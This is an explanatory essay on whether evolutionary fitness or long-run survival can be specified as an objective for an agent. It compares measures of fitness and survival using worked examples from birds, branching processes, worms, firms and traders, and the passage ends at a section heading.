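# Can evolutionary fitness or long-run survival be specified as an objective for an agent?

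## What has to be fixed before fitness or survival can serve as an objective?

In the theory of natural selection, fitness measures how well organisms of a given type survive and reproduce in a given environment. People also speak more loosely of an animal "maximizing its fitness" or a machine "aiming at survival", without specifying exactly what quantity the animal or machine should maximize.

An objective is a rule that ranks possible outcomes or policies and, where possible, specifies how much better one is than another. The words "fitness" and "survival" alone do not provide such a ranking. The biologist Stearns defined fitness as "Something everyone understands but no one can define precisely". Abrams (2012), in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness*, used this remark as a starting point for sorting the many definitions in use.

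### Natural selection and its basic measures

Natural selection happens when members of a population differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring tend to inherit those differences. Types that leave more offspring then become more common.

Biologists measure evolutionary success in several ways. An individual's lifetime reproductive success is the number of offspring it produces over its life. Biologists can also measure the success of a lineage, which is an individual together with all its descendants. The absolute fitness of a type is the expected number of surviving offspring per member over a complete life cycle, and its relative fitness is its absolute fitness divided by the population average.

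In a population of 100 plants that reproduce asexually, half are type A and half are type B. Each A plant leaves three surviving offspring and each B plant leaves one. The average is two, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5, and A's share of the next generation is 50% times 1.5, or 75%. If the climate is worse, so that an A plant leaves 0.6 offspring on average and a B plant 0.2, the relative fitnesses are the same. A's share still rises to 75% after one generation and 90% after two, but the population falls from 100 plants to 40 and then to 20.

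Relative fitness doesn't measure whether a population will survive. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, point out that standard models of relative fitness set population size from outside the model, so the population never declines, however badly its members do. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (2026) notes that questions about extinction call for absolute fitness, while relative fitness compares one genotype with another. A policy could score very well on relative fitness while heading for extinction, as long as its rivals declined faster.

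### Five choices

To use fitness or survival as an objective, one has to specify whose fitness or survival it is, what counts as a survivor or a copy, the time horizon, how to combine uncertain outcomes, and which environments to assume.

The bearer is the thing whose survival or reproduction one counts, such as a gene, an organism, a lineage, a species or a program. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, Williams chose the gene and held that its success depends only on how effective it is, on average, at producing individuals that can spread it. Smith and colleagues assign births, deaths and growth to organisms, but say the long-run results are easiest to understand as properties of genetic lineages, each made up of all the copies of a gene that descend from a single mutation. Even what counts as an organism can be unclear. When a yeast cell divides, a biologist who studies cells records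 a birth, while one who studies colonies records growth.

Measuring reproductive success also requires identifying offspring. This is easy for most animals but much harder for clonal organisms, or for a termite colony that lives together with a fungus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry describes two proposals prompted by such cases. Van Valen suggested counting the energy that a community controls. Bouchard suggested counting persistence, so that lineage X is fitter than lineage Y if it has a higher propensity to last for some amount of time Z. Bouchard's definition covers living things that adapt without reproducing, but someone still has to choose Z. Programs raise the same difficulty, since an idle backup, a second running copy and a retrained version might or might not each count as the program's survival.

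Z is an example of a horizon, the stretch of future time over which an objective counts outcomes. Sober (2001) asked why a definition of fitness should stop after one generation. The unit of time also matters. Suppose members of a type give birth at a steady rate b and die at a steady rate d. Smith and colleagues show that each member then leaves b/d offspring on average, while the population grows at the rate b − d. If b = 0.2 and d = 0.1 a year, each member leaves two offspring on average and the population grows at a rate of 0.1 a year. If both rates double, members still leave two offspring each, but the growth rate doubles to 0.2. The faster type is therefore ahead when growth is measured per year, even though the two types are equal when it is measured per generation.

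Nobody knows in advance how many descendants an organism will leave, so an objective also needs a rule that turns the possible outcomes into one score. Smith and colleagues compared two such rules in a model of an annual plant and found that they favored different germination rates. The plant's seeds either germinate or wait in the soil, and in a drought year, which comes one year in twenty, the germinated plants produce no seed. For a new type on empty ground, the long-run growth rate (the average yearly increase in the logarithm of its numbers) was highest when about 80% of the seeds germinated each year. With the same plants and weather, the probability that the type would last at least twenty generations was highest at a moderately low germination rate.

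The remaining choice is the environment, which includes the other organisms living there. A type with high absolute fitness fills its habitat, and the crowding then lowers its fitness, so a fitness value that holds while the type is rare may not hold once it is common. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, includes several of these choices in defining fitness as an ability to survive and reproduce in particular environments, in particular populations, for a specified number of generations.

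Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, argue that no measure of fitness is correct for every purpose, because the right one depends on the question and the model's assumptions. Abrams (2009) similarly holds that one type is fitter than another only relative to some chosen evolutionary effect. A researcher can use one measure for extinction and another for the speed of spread, but an agent with a single objective has to choose between two options even when those measures rank them in opposite orders.

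### One bird and its eggs

A small songbird in spring can skip breeding, lay five eggs or lay nine. Large broods are risky because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, chicks that share food equally may all starve on an amount that would have kept fewer alive. The figures below are invented but reflect this risk, and good and poor summers are equally likely.

| | No eggs | Five eggs | Nine eggs |
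|---|---|---|---|
| Young that reach breeding age, good summer | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Young that reach breeding age, poor summer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mother's chance of living to next spring | 70% | 50% | 10% |

If the objective is the average number of a female's own young, from this season alone, that reach breeding age, she should lay nine eggs rather than five, because nine give 2 and five give 1.5. Each choice in this definition can be changed in turn while the others stay the same.

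- **Bearer.** Count copies of one of her genes among this season's young. Each of her own young has a one-half chance of inheriting a given copy, and each child of her full sister has a one-quarter chance of carrying it by common descent. If her help would add five young to her sister's nest, helping yields 1.25 copies on average against 1 from nine eggs of her own, and she should lay none.
- **Survivor or copy.** Count only the bird herself as a survivor. She should again lay none, and live to next spring with a chance of 70%.
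- **Horizon.** Count her whole life, and suppose that she repeats her choice every spring at the same risk. With five eggs she breeds in two springs on average and leaves 3 young. With nine she breeds in about 1.1 springs and leaves 2.2. She should lay five.
- **Uncertain outcomes.** Replace the average with the chance of leaving at least one young bird that breeds. Five eggs make this certain, nine make it an even bet, and five is better.
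- **Environments.** Let three summers in four be poor. Five eggs now average 1.25 young and nine average 1. Five is better here too.

Each change by itself overturns the advice to lay nine, and all six objectives could pass in conversation for "fitness" or "survival".

### Selection criterion, as-if objective, pursued goal

Suppose ornithologists find birds of this kind laying five eggs, and someone says they do so because five eggs maximize fitness. This could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

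The speaker may mean that fitness is the selection criterion, the quantity that determines which types spread, whether or not any agent represents it. On this reading, five-egg layers became common because they left more descendants than other layers. This is a claim about a population over many generations. Williams's account of the gene is a claim of this kind, but it is easy to mistake for one about what animals want because it uses the word "maximize".

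A different claim is that fitness is an as-if objective, meaning that it correctly summarizes an agent's behaviour even though the agent does not represent it. This claim is about individuals, and it predicts how they will behave when conditions change. If food becomes richer, for instance, clutch sizes should move towards the new best number. Birds might not adjust this way even if selection had favoured five eggs over every alternative that ever appeared, because selection can only act on variants that mutation has supplied. Smith and colleagues keep the two claims separate. They model which strategies tend to evolve, and they expressly decline to claim that evolution maximizes fitness under any of its definitions.

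The speaker may also mean that the bird pursues fitness as a goal, an outcome that it represents and uses to choose its actions. Smith and colleagues attribute the germinating seed's strategy to partly random gene circuitry that gives each seed a certain chance of germinating. Such a seed can behave as if it were hedging against drought, yet it does not represent droughts or descendants. A person, by contrast, may want many great-grandchildren and plan for them, whether or not that wish helps any type to spread. To show that an agent pursues fitness, we have to find out what it represents and how it chooses, and a record of successful reproduction is not enough to establish either.

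### The tautology problem and the propensity reply

Even as a selection criterion, fitness faces the old objection that it is circular. Herbert Spencer summed up Darwin's theory in 1864 as the survival of the fittest. If "the fittest" simply means those that survive and reproduce, the slogan is true by definition and explains nothing. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness this way; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". *Towards the Construction of a Mathematically Rigorous Framework* (2019) contrasts fitness read off after the fact with fitness derived beforehand from measurable features of organisms. The difference matters in practice for an objective, because a score that exists only once the descendants have been counted cannot help an agent choose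 between actions, such as a bird laying five eggs or nine.

One way to avoid the circularity is to define fitness without mentioning offspring. Following Dennett, one could say that the fitter organism is the one whose traits better solve the "design problems" its environment sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. Nobody can list these problems or measure how fully an organism has solved them. And something seems to count as a problem because it stands in the way of leaving descendants, so the original circularity returns.

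Brandon in 1978, and Mills and Beatty in 1979, took another approach, now known as the propensity interpretation. They defined fitness as a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring, as distinct from the number actually left. Fitness in this sense is like fragility. A fragile glass may sit in a cupboard for a century without breaking, and if it does break, its fragility helps to explain why. Similarly, a bird's traits and surroundings may give it excellent prospects before a hailstorm kills all its chicks. Under this definition, "the fitter bird left more young" can be false, so the statement is no longer empty.

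The proposal needs a number, usually the expected number of offspring, which is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the early definition in another form, on which x is fitter than y in environment E if x has a probability above one half of leaving more offspring than y. The two forms can rank options differently. Suppose six in ten of the songbird's summers are poor. Laying nine eggs then gives a higher expected number of young than laying five (1.6 against 1.4), but the five-egg bird is fitter on the encyclopedia's definition because it leaves more young in six summers out of ten. Using probable rather than actual offspring makes it possible to rank options in advance, but we still have to choose a rule for combining outcomes.

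Beatty himself later criticized the propensity account. He and Finsen asked, among other things, why fitness should be measured over one generation, and philosophers have since produced a series of cases in which the type with the higher expected number of offspring is not the fitter one. In *Fitness As a Function*, Byerly objected that propensity accounts miss the distinction between a genotype's actual rate of increase and an organism's adaptedness, which is closer to what Darwin had in mind.

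Fitness is also hard to estimate from offspring counts. Suppose two populations have produced offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but the ratio in the next generation is 5 to 5. Either the change is due to chance, or 7 to 3 was a poor estimate of fitness. Biologists cannot tell which from the earlier counts, because chance may have affected those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that they need some independent way to judge how well the organisms' traits deal with their surroundings, and this is a reason to keep the notion of design problems despite its vagueness.

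Defenders of the statistical view deny that fitness, as population models use the term, is a cause. Matthen and Ariew separate the everyday sense of fitness, in which an organism suits its environment, from "predictive fitness", which biologists use to forecast how common a trait will become. They say predictive fitness measures evolutionary change without causing it. Walsh and others likewise regard selection as a pattern made up of individual births and deaths. In their favour, a trait's success can depend on the size and structure of the whole population, which are not properties of a single organism, just as entropy is not a property of a single gas molecule. Millstein and Stephens reply that selection is a cause acting at the level of populations, and other philosophers insist that fitness can explain something only if it is a causal property of individuals.

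The dispute does not prevent fitness from serving as an objective. A shop's annual profit is also a statistic, and the owner can still try to increase it. The statistical view casts doubt on the explanation "this trait spread because it was fitter". If Matthen and Ariew are right, predictive fitness only describes the spread, and the causes are the particular food supplies, storms and winters that the birds experienced.

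## Can long-run survival be measured by a single number?

Survival looks like a simpler objective than reproductive success. Anyone who counts offspring has to decide how much better three are than two, whereas a lineage either still exists at a given time or doesn't. In *The three faces of ecological fitness*, Peacock (2011) thinks that biologists have paid survival too little attention. A grove of quaking aspen, often a single clone covering several acres, succeeds mainly by lasting, and some clones may be up to a million years old. Peacock adds that competitive ability may explain how a new species established itself but not why it is still there millions of years later.

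Survival is simple to measure only when the date is given. Over an open-ended future, each policy gives the agent some chance of surviving ten years, another of surviving a thousand, and so on, and there are several ways to rank policies by these chances.

### Four measures

Let S(t) be the probability that the bearer is still alive t years from now. S(0) is its chance of getting through any immediate danger. The hazard in year n, hₙ, is the probability of dying in that year, given survival so far, so S(t) equals S(0) × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ). We can calculate four measures from these probabilities.

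- The probability of surviving to a date T is S(T).
- The expected lifetime, or expected time to extinction, is S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + …, which is the average number of years that the bearer lives to begin.
- The probability of surviving forever is the value that S(T) approaches as T grows without limit.
- The discounted expected lifetime is S(0) + βS(1) + β²S(2) + …, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1 and makes later years count for less.

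Biologists have proposed two of these as definitions of fitness. In 1953 Thoday defined fitness as the probability that a "unit of evolution" would survive for some long period, and suggested 100 million years. In 1984 Cooper defined it as the expected time to extinction. Pence and Ramsey reject both definitions in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (2013).

### Three policies

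Suppose an agent can choose among three policies. Policy A has a hazard of 1% a year. Policy B has a 30% chance of immediate death, followed by a hazard of 0.5% a year. Policy C has a 90% chance of immediate death, but if the agent survives, it faces no further hazard.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting 50 years | 60.5% | 54.5% | 10% |
| Chance of lasting 200 years | 13.4% | 25.7% | 10% |
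| Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 0.004% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Expected lifetime in years | 100 | 140 | infinite |
| Chance of lasting forever | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Discounted lifetime, β = 0.99 | 50.3 | 46.8 | 10 |
| Discounted lifetime, β = 0.999 | 91.0 | 116.8 | 100 |
| Discounted lifetime, β = 0.9999 | 99.0 | 137.3 | 1,000 |

A gives the agent the best chance of reaching any date up to about 71 years away, B is best from there to about 388 years, and C is best beyond that. Two agents who accept every figure in the table will therefore choose differently if one cares about surviving the next fifty years and the other about surviving the next thousand.

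Expected lifetime ranks C first, then B, then A, even though the median lifetime is longer under A (69 years) than under B (67 years). B has the higher average because agents that survive its first danger sometimes live for several centuries.

Discounting still involves choosing a timescale, because the best policy depends on the discount factor β. It changes from A to B to C in the last three rows. Suppose we pick a date at random by starting from today, stopping with probability 1 − β, and otherwise moving on to the next year and repeating. The chance of being alive on that date is (1 − β) times the discounted expected lifetime. With β = 0.99, this chance is 50% for A, 47% for B and 10% for C. Ranking policies by discounted lifetime is therefore the same as ranking them by the chance of surviving to a random date, which is on average about 100 years away for β = 0.99, 1,000 years for 0.999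 and 10,000 years for 0.9999.

Choosing a discount factor therefore means choosing a time horizon, and small changes in it can change which option is best. The agent should switch from A to B when β passes about 0.9934 and from B to C when it passes about 0.9992. These thresholds correspond to yearly discounts of about 0.7% and 0.1%. People who set a discount factor for some other reason, such as mathematical convenience or the interest rate, may commit themselves to a view about the far future without noticing. The same holds for artificial agents that receive a discounted reward for staying alive.

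### The objections to Thoday and Cooper

Pence and Ramsey object mainly that Thoday's date is arbitrary. They see no defensible reason to count an event one year before the hundred million years are up and ignore one that happens a year after.

This objection seems right against a general definition of fitness, because nothing about bacteria or elephants singles out a hundred million years. It is weaker against an objective, because a designer may have a good reason to choose a particular date, as when building a store for waste that stays dangerous for ten thousand years. The exact year also matters less than Pence and Ramsey's example suggests. After 70 years, A's chance of survival is 49.5% and B's is 49.3%, so an agent that sets the date slightly wrong loses almost nothing. It loses a lot only if it gets the scale wrong, for example by planning for fifty years when it cares about a thousand.

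In laboratory work, the experiment's design can set the date. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* describes an experiment on groups of cells in which surviving groups replaced those that died out. Every surviving group had the same chance of reproducing, so a genotype could only do better by avoiding extinction. The usual test measures how fast a type grows in competition with its ancestor, so it would not have detected this advantage. The researchers instead put copies of each genotype through one further life cycle and counted how many lineages died out. This is Thoday's measure with a horizon of one life cycle.

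Pence and Ramsey also warn that if evolution is chaotic, the probability of surviving to Thoday's date may have no definite value. This objection is weak because their own theory starts by assigning a probability to every population of descendants that an organism might have. We can add up the probabilities of the populations in which somebody is alive on the chosen date. Their preferred measure is more vulnerable to chaos than Thoday's, since it requires a limit to exist as time goes to infinity, and they assume non-chaotic dynamics to guarantee that it does.

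They argue against Cooper that expected time to extinction is only loosely related to the other measures biologists use. A fundamental definition of fitness should let us derive the standard measures, such as the average number of offspring, and Cooper's does not. They are right, but an objective doesn't have to meet this requirement. An agent can try to last as long as possible even if no one can derive its birth rate from its expected time to extinction.

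Expected lifetime has a different weakness as an objective, because a tiny chance of an enormous lifetime can outweigh everything else. A policy that gives the agent a one-in-a-million chance of living for a billion years, and otherwise kills it at once, has an expected lifetime of 1,000 years. That is ten times the expected lifetime of policy A, yet hardly anyone who was trying to survive would choose the gamble.

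Brandon raised a broader objection to both definitions. Selection works one generation at a time and has no foresight, so he asked how it could respond to a lineage's chances in the distant future. In *The Two Faces of Fitness* (2001), Sober replies that a long-term probability involves no more foresight than a short-term one. He compares two babies. Suppose the first has a 95% chance of reaching age 20 and, if it does, an 80% chance of reaching 60, while both chances are 90% for the second. The first baby is more likely to reach 20, but multiplying the shorter-term chances shows that the second is more likely to reach 60, by 81% to 76%. Pence and Ramsey make a similar point with uranium, whose half-life describes what will happen over thousands of years, although no atom's decay depends on the future.

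Brandon also had a practical worry, since nobody knows how to estimate whether an organism will have descendants in the distant future. Sober accepts this for forecasts but points out that when biologists study the past, long-term outcomes can be easier to determine than short-term ones. A reconstructed family tree may show that one trait replaced another, but biologists can't recover how many offspring each type left in a single generation 60 million years ago. This is a good defence of long-term survival as a concept for historians of life. It doesn't help an agent that has to choose now, so Brandon's worry remains a difficulty for survival as an objective.

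Sober disliked Thoday's reasons for looking so far ahead. Thoday wanted a definition of evolutionary progress, and he often appealed to the good of the species without recognizing that it can conflict with the good of individual organisms. His phrase "unit of evolution" also doesn't specify what kind of thing has fitness.

Pence and Ramsey replace both definitions with a long-run growth rate, based on the average logarithm of the number of descendants. This rate can't measure survival, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the resulting fitness is zero if every possible lineage eventually dies out. Taken literally, the formula gives zero to any organism with even a small chance of dying childless. Pence and Ramsey avoid this by assuming that extinction never quite happens. They admit that this assumption is biologically unrealistic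 and suggest, as one remedy, treating a population as extinct when it falls below some small size.

### What survival forever requires

The probability of surviving forever is an attractive objective because it needs no date or discount factor, but it is very often zero. If the hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, however low, death is certain in the end. At a hazard of one in a million a year, the chance of survival halves about every 693,000 years and so tends to zero.

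The chance of surviving forever can be zero even if the yearly hazard keeps falling. If the yearly hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n years is (1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. If the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival approaches one half instead. In general, provided that no single year is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving forever is positive exactly when the sum of all future hazards is finite. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65.

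If all of an agent's available policies are like A and B, each has zero probability of surviving forever, so that probability can't rank them. Expected lifetime can't rank policies that have some chance of lasting forever, because it is infinite for all of them, whether the chance is 10% or 90%. It is also infinite for some policies under which death is certain. For example, if the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the expected lifetime is the divergent sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

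One could combine the two measures by comparing the chances of lasting forever first, then using expected lifetime to break ties. This would rank a policy with a 0.1% chance of permanence and a 99.9% chance of immediate death above one with a guaranteed lifetime of a million years. Policies that are certain to end but have infinite expected lifetimes would still tie.

### Family lines that grow and die out

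Hazards can fall towards zero when a lineage keeps multiplying, because the lineage dies out only if every member's line does. The mathematics of this goes back to a puzzle about surnames. In *Extinction, Persistence, and Evolution*, Jagers (2011) recounts that Malthus noticed that 379 of the 487 bourgeois families of Berne died out between 1583 and 1783. Galton later asked what proportion of surnames would disappear if each man had given chances of leaving no sons, one son, two sons and so on.

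The model that answers Galton's question is a branching process, in which every individual reproduces independently and with the same probabilities. Let q be the probability that a line starting with one individual dies out. If the founder has k children, the whole line dies out only if all k of their lines do, which has probability qᵏ. Averaging over the possible family sizes gives

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …,

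where pₖ is the probability of having k children. The number 1 always solves this equation, and Galton and his collaborator Watson concluded that every surname is bound to disappear. They had overlooked a second solution. When the average number of children is above one, the equation has another solution below 1, and that is the correct extinction probability. Bienaymé had known this as early as 1845, but his work was unknown in England.

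Two hypothetical types of organism reproduce asexually. Members of the steady type leave no offspring with probability 1/4 and two with probability 3/4, so they average 1.5. The probability q that a line with one founder dies out is the smaller solution of q = 1/4 + (3/4)q², which is 1/3. Members of the risky type leave no offspring with probability 0.8 and ten with probability 0.2. They average 2, but the equation for them is q = 0.8 + 0.2q¹⁰, which gives an extinction probability of about 0.83.

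After ten generations, the expected number of descendants is about 58 for a founder of the steady type and 1,024 for one of the risky type. The risky type is therefore better for maximizing the expected number of descendants, but the steady type is better for avoiding extinction. These objectives conflict most when the population is small. With ten founders, the risky type's extinction probability falls to about 16%, and with fifty it falls to roughly 0.01%. An agent that controlled a large population could choose the risky type with little danger of extinction.

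In real animals, too, a population can grow quickly while most family lines die out. Jagers used rough survival and birth rates for North Atlantic harbour seals. A female bears no young in her first three years, then has a 20% chance of a daughter in the fourth year and a 45% chance in each later year. Many females die before they can breed. A female has three daughters on average, so the population would grow quickly, yet 65% of the family lines die out.

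Smith and colleagues describe a related result for a new mutation in a population that otherwise holds steady. Carriers of the mutation leave 1 + s offspring on average. When s is small, the mutation's chance of escaping extinction is about 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. If s is 0.05, the chance is 10% when the variance is 1 and 2.5% when the variance is 4. They conclude that the average number of offspring can't summarize evolutionary success, even in such a simple model.

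Having many members protects a lineage from extinction only if they don't all fail together. If ten living members of the steady type reproduce independently, the chance that none leaves offspring is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Sober describes a population that starts with ten individuals and each year either triples or dies out, with equal probability, however large it has become. After ten years its expected size is about 577, because it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having 590,490 members and is otherwise extinct. Its expected size continues to grow by 50% a year, even though it is certain to die out eventually.

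A branching process can last forever only because it can grow forever, which no population on Earth can do. Jagers proves that if a population always runs at least some risk of dying out while it stays below a given size, it either dies out or eventually grows past every limit. So if its expected size stays bounded, it dies out with probability one. If the objective is the probability of surviving forever, every policy that keeps a population within the limits of a planet therefore scores zero.

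The time until extinction can still differ enormously. In Jagers's example, each individual leaves two offspring with probability K/(K + N) and otherwise none, where N is the current population and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which births replace deaths. The mean time to extinction is at most eᴷ generations, which is about 22,000 for K = 10 and about 5 × 10²¹ for K = 50. The typical survival time also grows exponentially with K once a population has come close to its carrying capacity.

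A population in steady decline gains far less from being large. *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) notes that when numbers fall exponentially, the time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of the starting size. If a population shrinks by 10% a year, a thousand individuals fall to one in about 66 years, and a million take only twice as long. An agent trying to preserve a species for ten thousand years would therefore do better to stop a decline than to start with more individuals. The probability of surviving forever is zero in all of these cases, so it can't show that stopping the decline is better.

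### What counts as the same survivor

Over a hundred million years, a lineage may survive only by becoming something very different. Bourrat, Deaven and Villegas (2024), in *Evolvability*, imagine an ancient aquatic organism whose possible descendants include winged land animals. If one of those animals is alive today, should we say the aquatic organism's lineage has survived?

One answer is to count every descendant equally, as Pence and Ramsey do when they define an individual's fitness. Ramsey had earlier pointed out that in sexual species, relatedness halves with each generation, so after ten generations a descendant may owe only about a thousandth of its genes to a given ancestor. They reply that an organism either descends from a given ancestor or it doesn't. The rule is easy to state, but it gives full credit for a descendant that inherited almost none of its genes from the organism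 whose survival was supposed to matter.

A stricter rule would count only descendants of the same type. Suppose that, over a hundred million years, lineage X has a 60% chance of leaving descendants but only a 5% chance of leaving any that resemble the ancestor. For lineage Y, the chances are 30% and 25%. X is better if all descendants count, but Y is better under the stricter rule. The stricter rule also has the awkward consequence that a lineage can count as extinct because it adapted successfully. It would favour fish that stayed the same in a drying lake over fish whose descendants evolved to breathe air, as long as the lake lasted until the chosen date.

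Bourrat and colleagues propose separating the causes of long-term success. In their clearest case, dark moths survive better than light ones on polluted trees, neither type ever changes, and the pollution never ends. Long-term success then depends only on how well each type suits its present surroundings. Their next case compares the ancestor of the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile that has changed little since the Mesozoic, with the ancestor of a closely related species that died out. The two might have been equally well adapted at the time, but the tuatara's ancestor may have been a generalist whose descendants could cope with new conditions. Bourrat and colleagues call this robustness, and reserve "evolvability" for cases in which descendants succeed by changing type.

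They see it as an advantage that long-term fitness covers all of these. For someone choosing an objective, though, it matters a great deal which of them should count. An agent that wants its own kind to continue has reason to value robustness and be wary of evolvability, while one that only wants to leave some descendants should value both.

Other survivors keep their form while their parts are replaced. Peacock discusses organisms made up of several species living together, such as the protist *Mixotricha paradoxa*. The lineages within such an organism can evolve in response to one another while the whole continues as a single living system. As with the dividing yeast cell, what a biologist records depends on whether she follows the parts or the whole, and none of the four measures specifies which to count.

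### Firms and traders

Economists have studied a similar question about firms. Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can treat firms as profit maximizers because competition removes those that behave differently. If he was right, maximizing profit would be nearly equivalent to surviving.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found that maximizing profits can conflict with long-run survival. In their model, a firm holds a cash reserve that rises and falls with its uncertain earnings, and it fails when the reserve runs out. The owners want to maximize the discounted total of dividends. To achieve this, the firm pays out any earnings that would raise the reserve above a certain level, since money kept for a distant emergency is worth little to owners who discount the future. A firm that follows this policy is certain to fail eventually, while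 other policies give a positive chance of surviving forever. If some firms follow those other policies, then eventually almost all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profits.

In a simple model, a firm starts with five units of cash and each year gains one unit with probability 60% or loses one with probability 40%. If it keeps everything it earns, its chance of ever running out is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. If it pays out everything above five units, five losses in a row will always ruin it, and the chance of that in any five years stays at about 1%, so it will certainly fail eventually. The firm that keeps its cash gets safer as it grows, like a multiplying lineage, while the firm that pays dividends can't grow past a fixed size, like a population on a bounded planet. The owners of the second firm haven't made a mistake, because they wanted dividends and weren't aiming at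 survival for its own sake.

Economists usually say that a trader in a financial market survives if the trader's share of consumption doesn't shrink to nothing. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied markets in which traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. In these markets, among traders who discount the future equally, those with the most accurate predictions survive and the others are driven out, whatever their attitudes to risk.

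Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to traders who differ in patience. When the economy's total output stays within fixed limits, a trader's prospects depend on an index equal to the logarithm of the discount factor minus relative entropy, a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. Suppose the market depends each day on a fair coin toss. Ann knows that the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95 per day, while Bob thinks it lands heads 60% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.98. Ann's index is about −0.051 and Bob's is about −0.041, so Bob survives and Ann's share shrinks toward zero, because he saves enough more than she does to make up for his bad bets. Blume and Easley also found that when traders can't insure against every event, the more accurate trader may lose even to someone equally patient.

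The index is a selection criterion for this kind of market, and neither Ann nor Bob is trying to maximize it. Both want to consume, and Bob outlasts Ann because he is more willing to wait.

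## How many generations ahead must reproductive success be counted?

Biologists who study wild animals usually count offspring, because they can do so within a few years. Early propensity accounts likewise equated fitness with the expected number of offspring. Both measures stop after one generation, so they miss a trait's effects on grandchildren and later descendants.

### Delayed effects

Some *Drosophila* fruit fly species have a mutation called "grandchildless". As Pence and Ramsey describe it, a fly with this mutation leaves as many offspring as a normal fly, but all of them are sterile. If we count only offspring, the two flies are equally fit, even though the mutant's line will end with the next generation.

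Counting grandchildren would solve this problem, but other mutations take much longer to cause sterility. *trt-1 Is the Caenorhabditis elegans Catalytic Subunit of Telomerase* (Meier, Clejan and colleagues, 2006) describes small worms that lacked a working gene for telomerase, the enzyme that maintains the protective ends of chromosomes. The mutants had normal-sized broods at first, but their chromosome ends lost roughly 125 DNA letters per generation, until chromosomes began to fuse and the worms became sterile. In three strains, the researchers compared worms that carried an added working copy of the gene with siblings that did not. The siblings' lines were sterile within nine or ten generations, while the lines with the working gene were still fertile after 32, 22 and 17. The researchers grew hundreds of mutant strains to sterility and never saw one recover.

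However many generations we count, a mutation could cause sterility in the next one. Crow and Kimura wrote in 1956 that, from the standpoint of evolution, the measure of fitness is the number of descendants in future generations. This measure avoids stopping the count too early but doesn't specify which future generation to use.

A longer count also requires more assumptions about the environment. *Mutation, selection, and the prevalence of the Caenorhabditis elegans heat-sensitive mortal germline* (Saber, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) reports on 95 wild strains of the same worm, kept for up to 21 generations at 25°C, near the top of the range they can tolerate. Six strains became sterile in fewer than ten generations on average, and another 23 had milder forms of the condition. The severe form is fatal to a lineage in the laboratory, but the paper estimates that selection against it in nature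 is only about 0.1%.

This estimate comes from comparing how often mutation produces the condition with how common it is in the wild. If selection were strong, it would quickly remove each new case and the condition would be rarer than it is. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that mutation and selection are in balance and relies on a single new mutation among 67 laboratory lines, each kept for 250 generations. Selection might plausibly be weak, though, because one generation at 15°C usually restores fertility and it is unclear whether wild worms often stay hot for many generations in a row. A ten-generation count would therefore rank these strains very differently under constant heat than with an occasional cool spell.

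### Early and late breeders

Even a count over many generations can mislead if it ignores how long each generation takes, since types that grow equally per generation can grow at different rates per year. Pence and Ramsey compare two organisms that have the same number of offspring but at different ages. Suppose one has two offspring at age five, the other has two at age ten, and their descendants follow the same patterns. After fifty years, the early breeder's newest generation has 1,024 members, while the late breeder's has 32.

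Comparing the two lines on the same date solves this. The date can't be too early, since a count after one year would give both organisms zero.

Breeding early is an advantage only when numbers are growing. If each organism left exactly one offspring, both lines would stay the same size and the timing would make no difference. If each left half an offspring on average, after ten years the early breeder's line would have shrunk to a quarter of its original size and the late breeder's to a half. So we can't give early offspring a fixed bonus in an objective without knowing whether the population is growing or shrinking.

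### Sons, daughters and grandchildren

Fisher's 1930 explanation of the sex ratio requires counting grandchildren. Sober illustrates it with two mothers, one with five sons and five daughters and the other with ten daughters. Each has ten children, so the mix of sexes doesn't affect their fitness over one generation.

Suppose that 100 males and 200 females breed in the next generation and produce 600 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so males average six young each and females average three. A mother with ten daughters can expect 30 grandchildren, a mother with five of each can expect 45, and a mother with ten sons can expect 60. Selection therefore favours mothers who have more sons until males are no longer scarce. When the sexes are equally common, sons and daughters yield the same number of grandchildren on average, so no mother gains by changing the mix.

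Counting grandchildren explains why many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females, which counting offspring can't explain. A mother's best mix of sons and daughters also depends on the mix other mothers produce, so she couldn't calculate it from her own family alone.

Sober also imagines that some animals look after their grandchildren. The benefit would appear only in the number of grandchildren that survive to adulthood. He concludes that no limit on the number of generations can be set in advance, because what an organism does may affect its descendants any number of generations later.

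### Can selection respond to the distant future?

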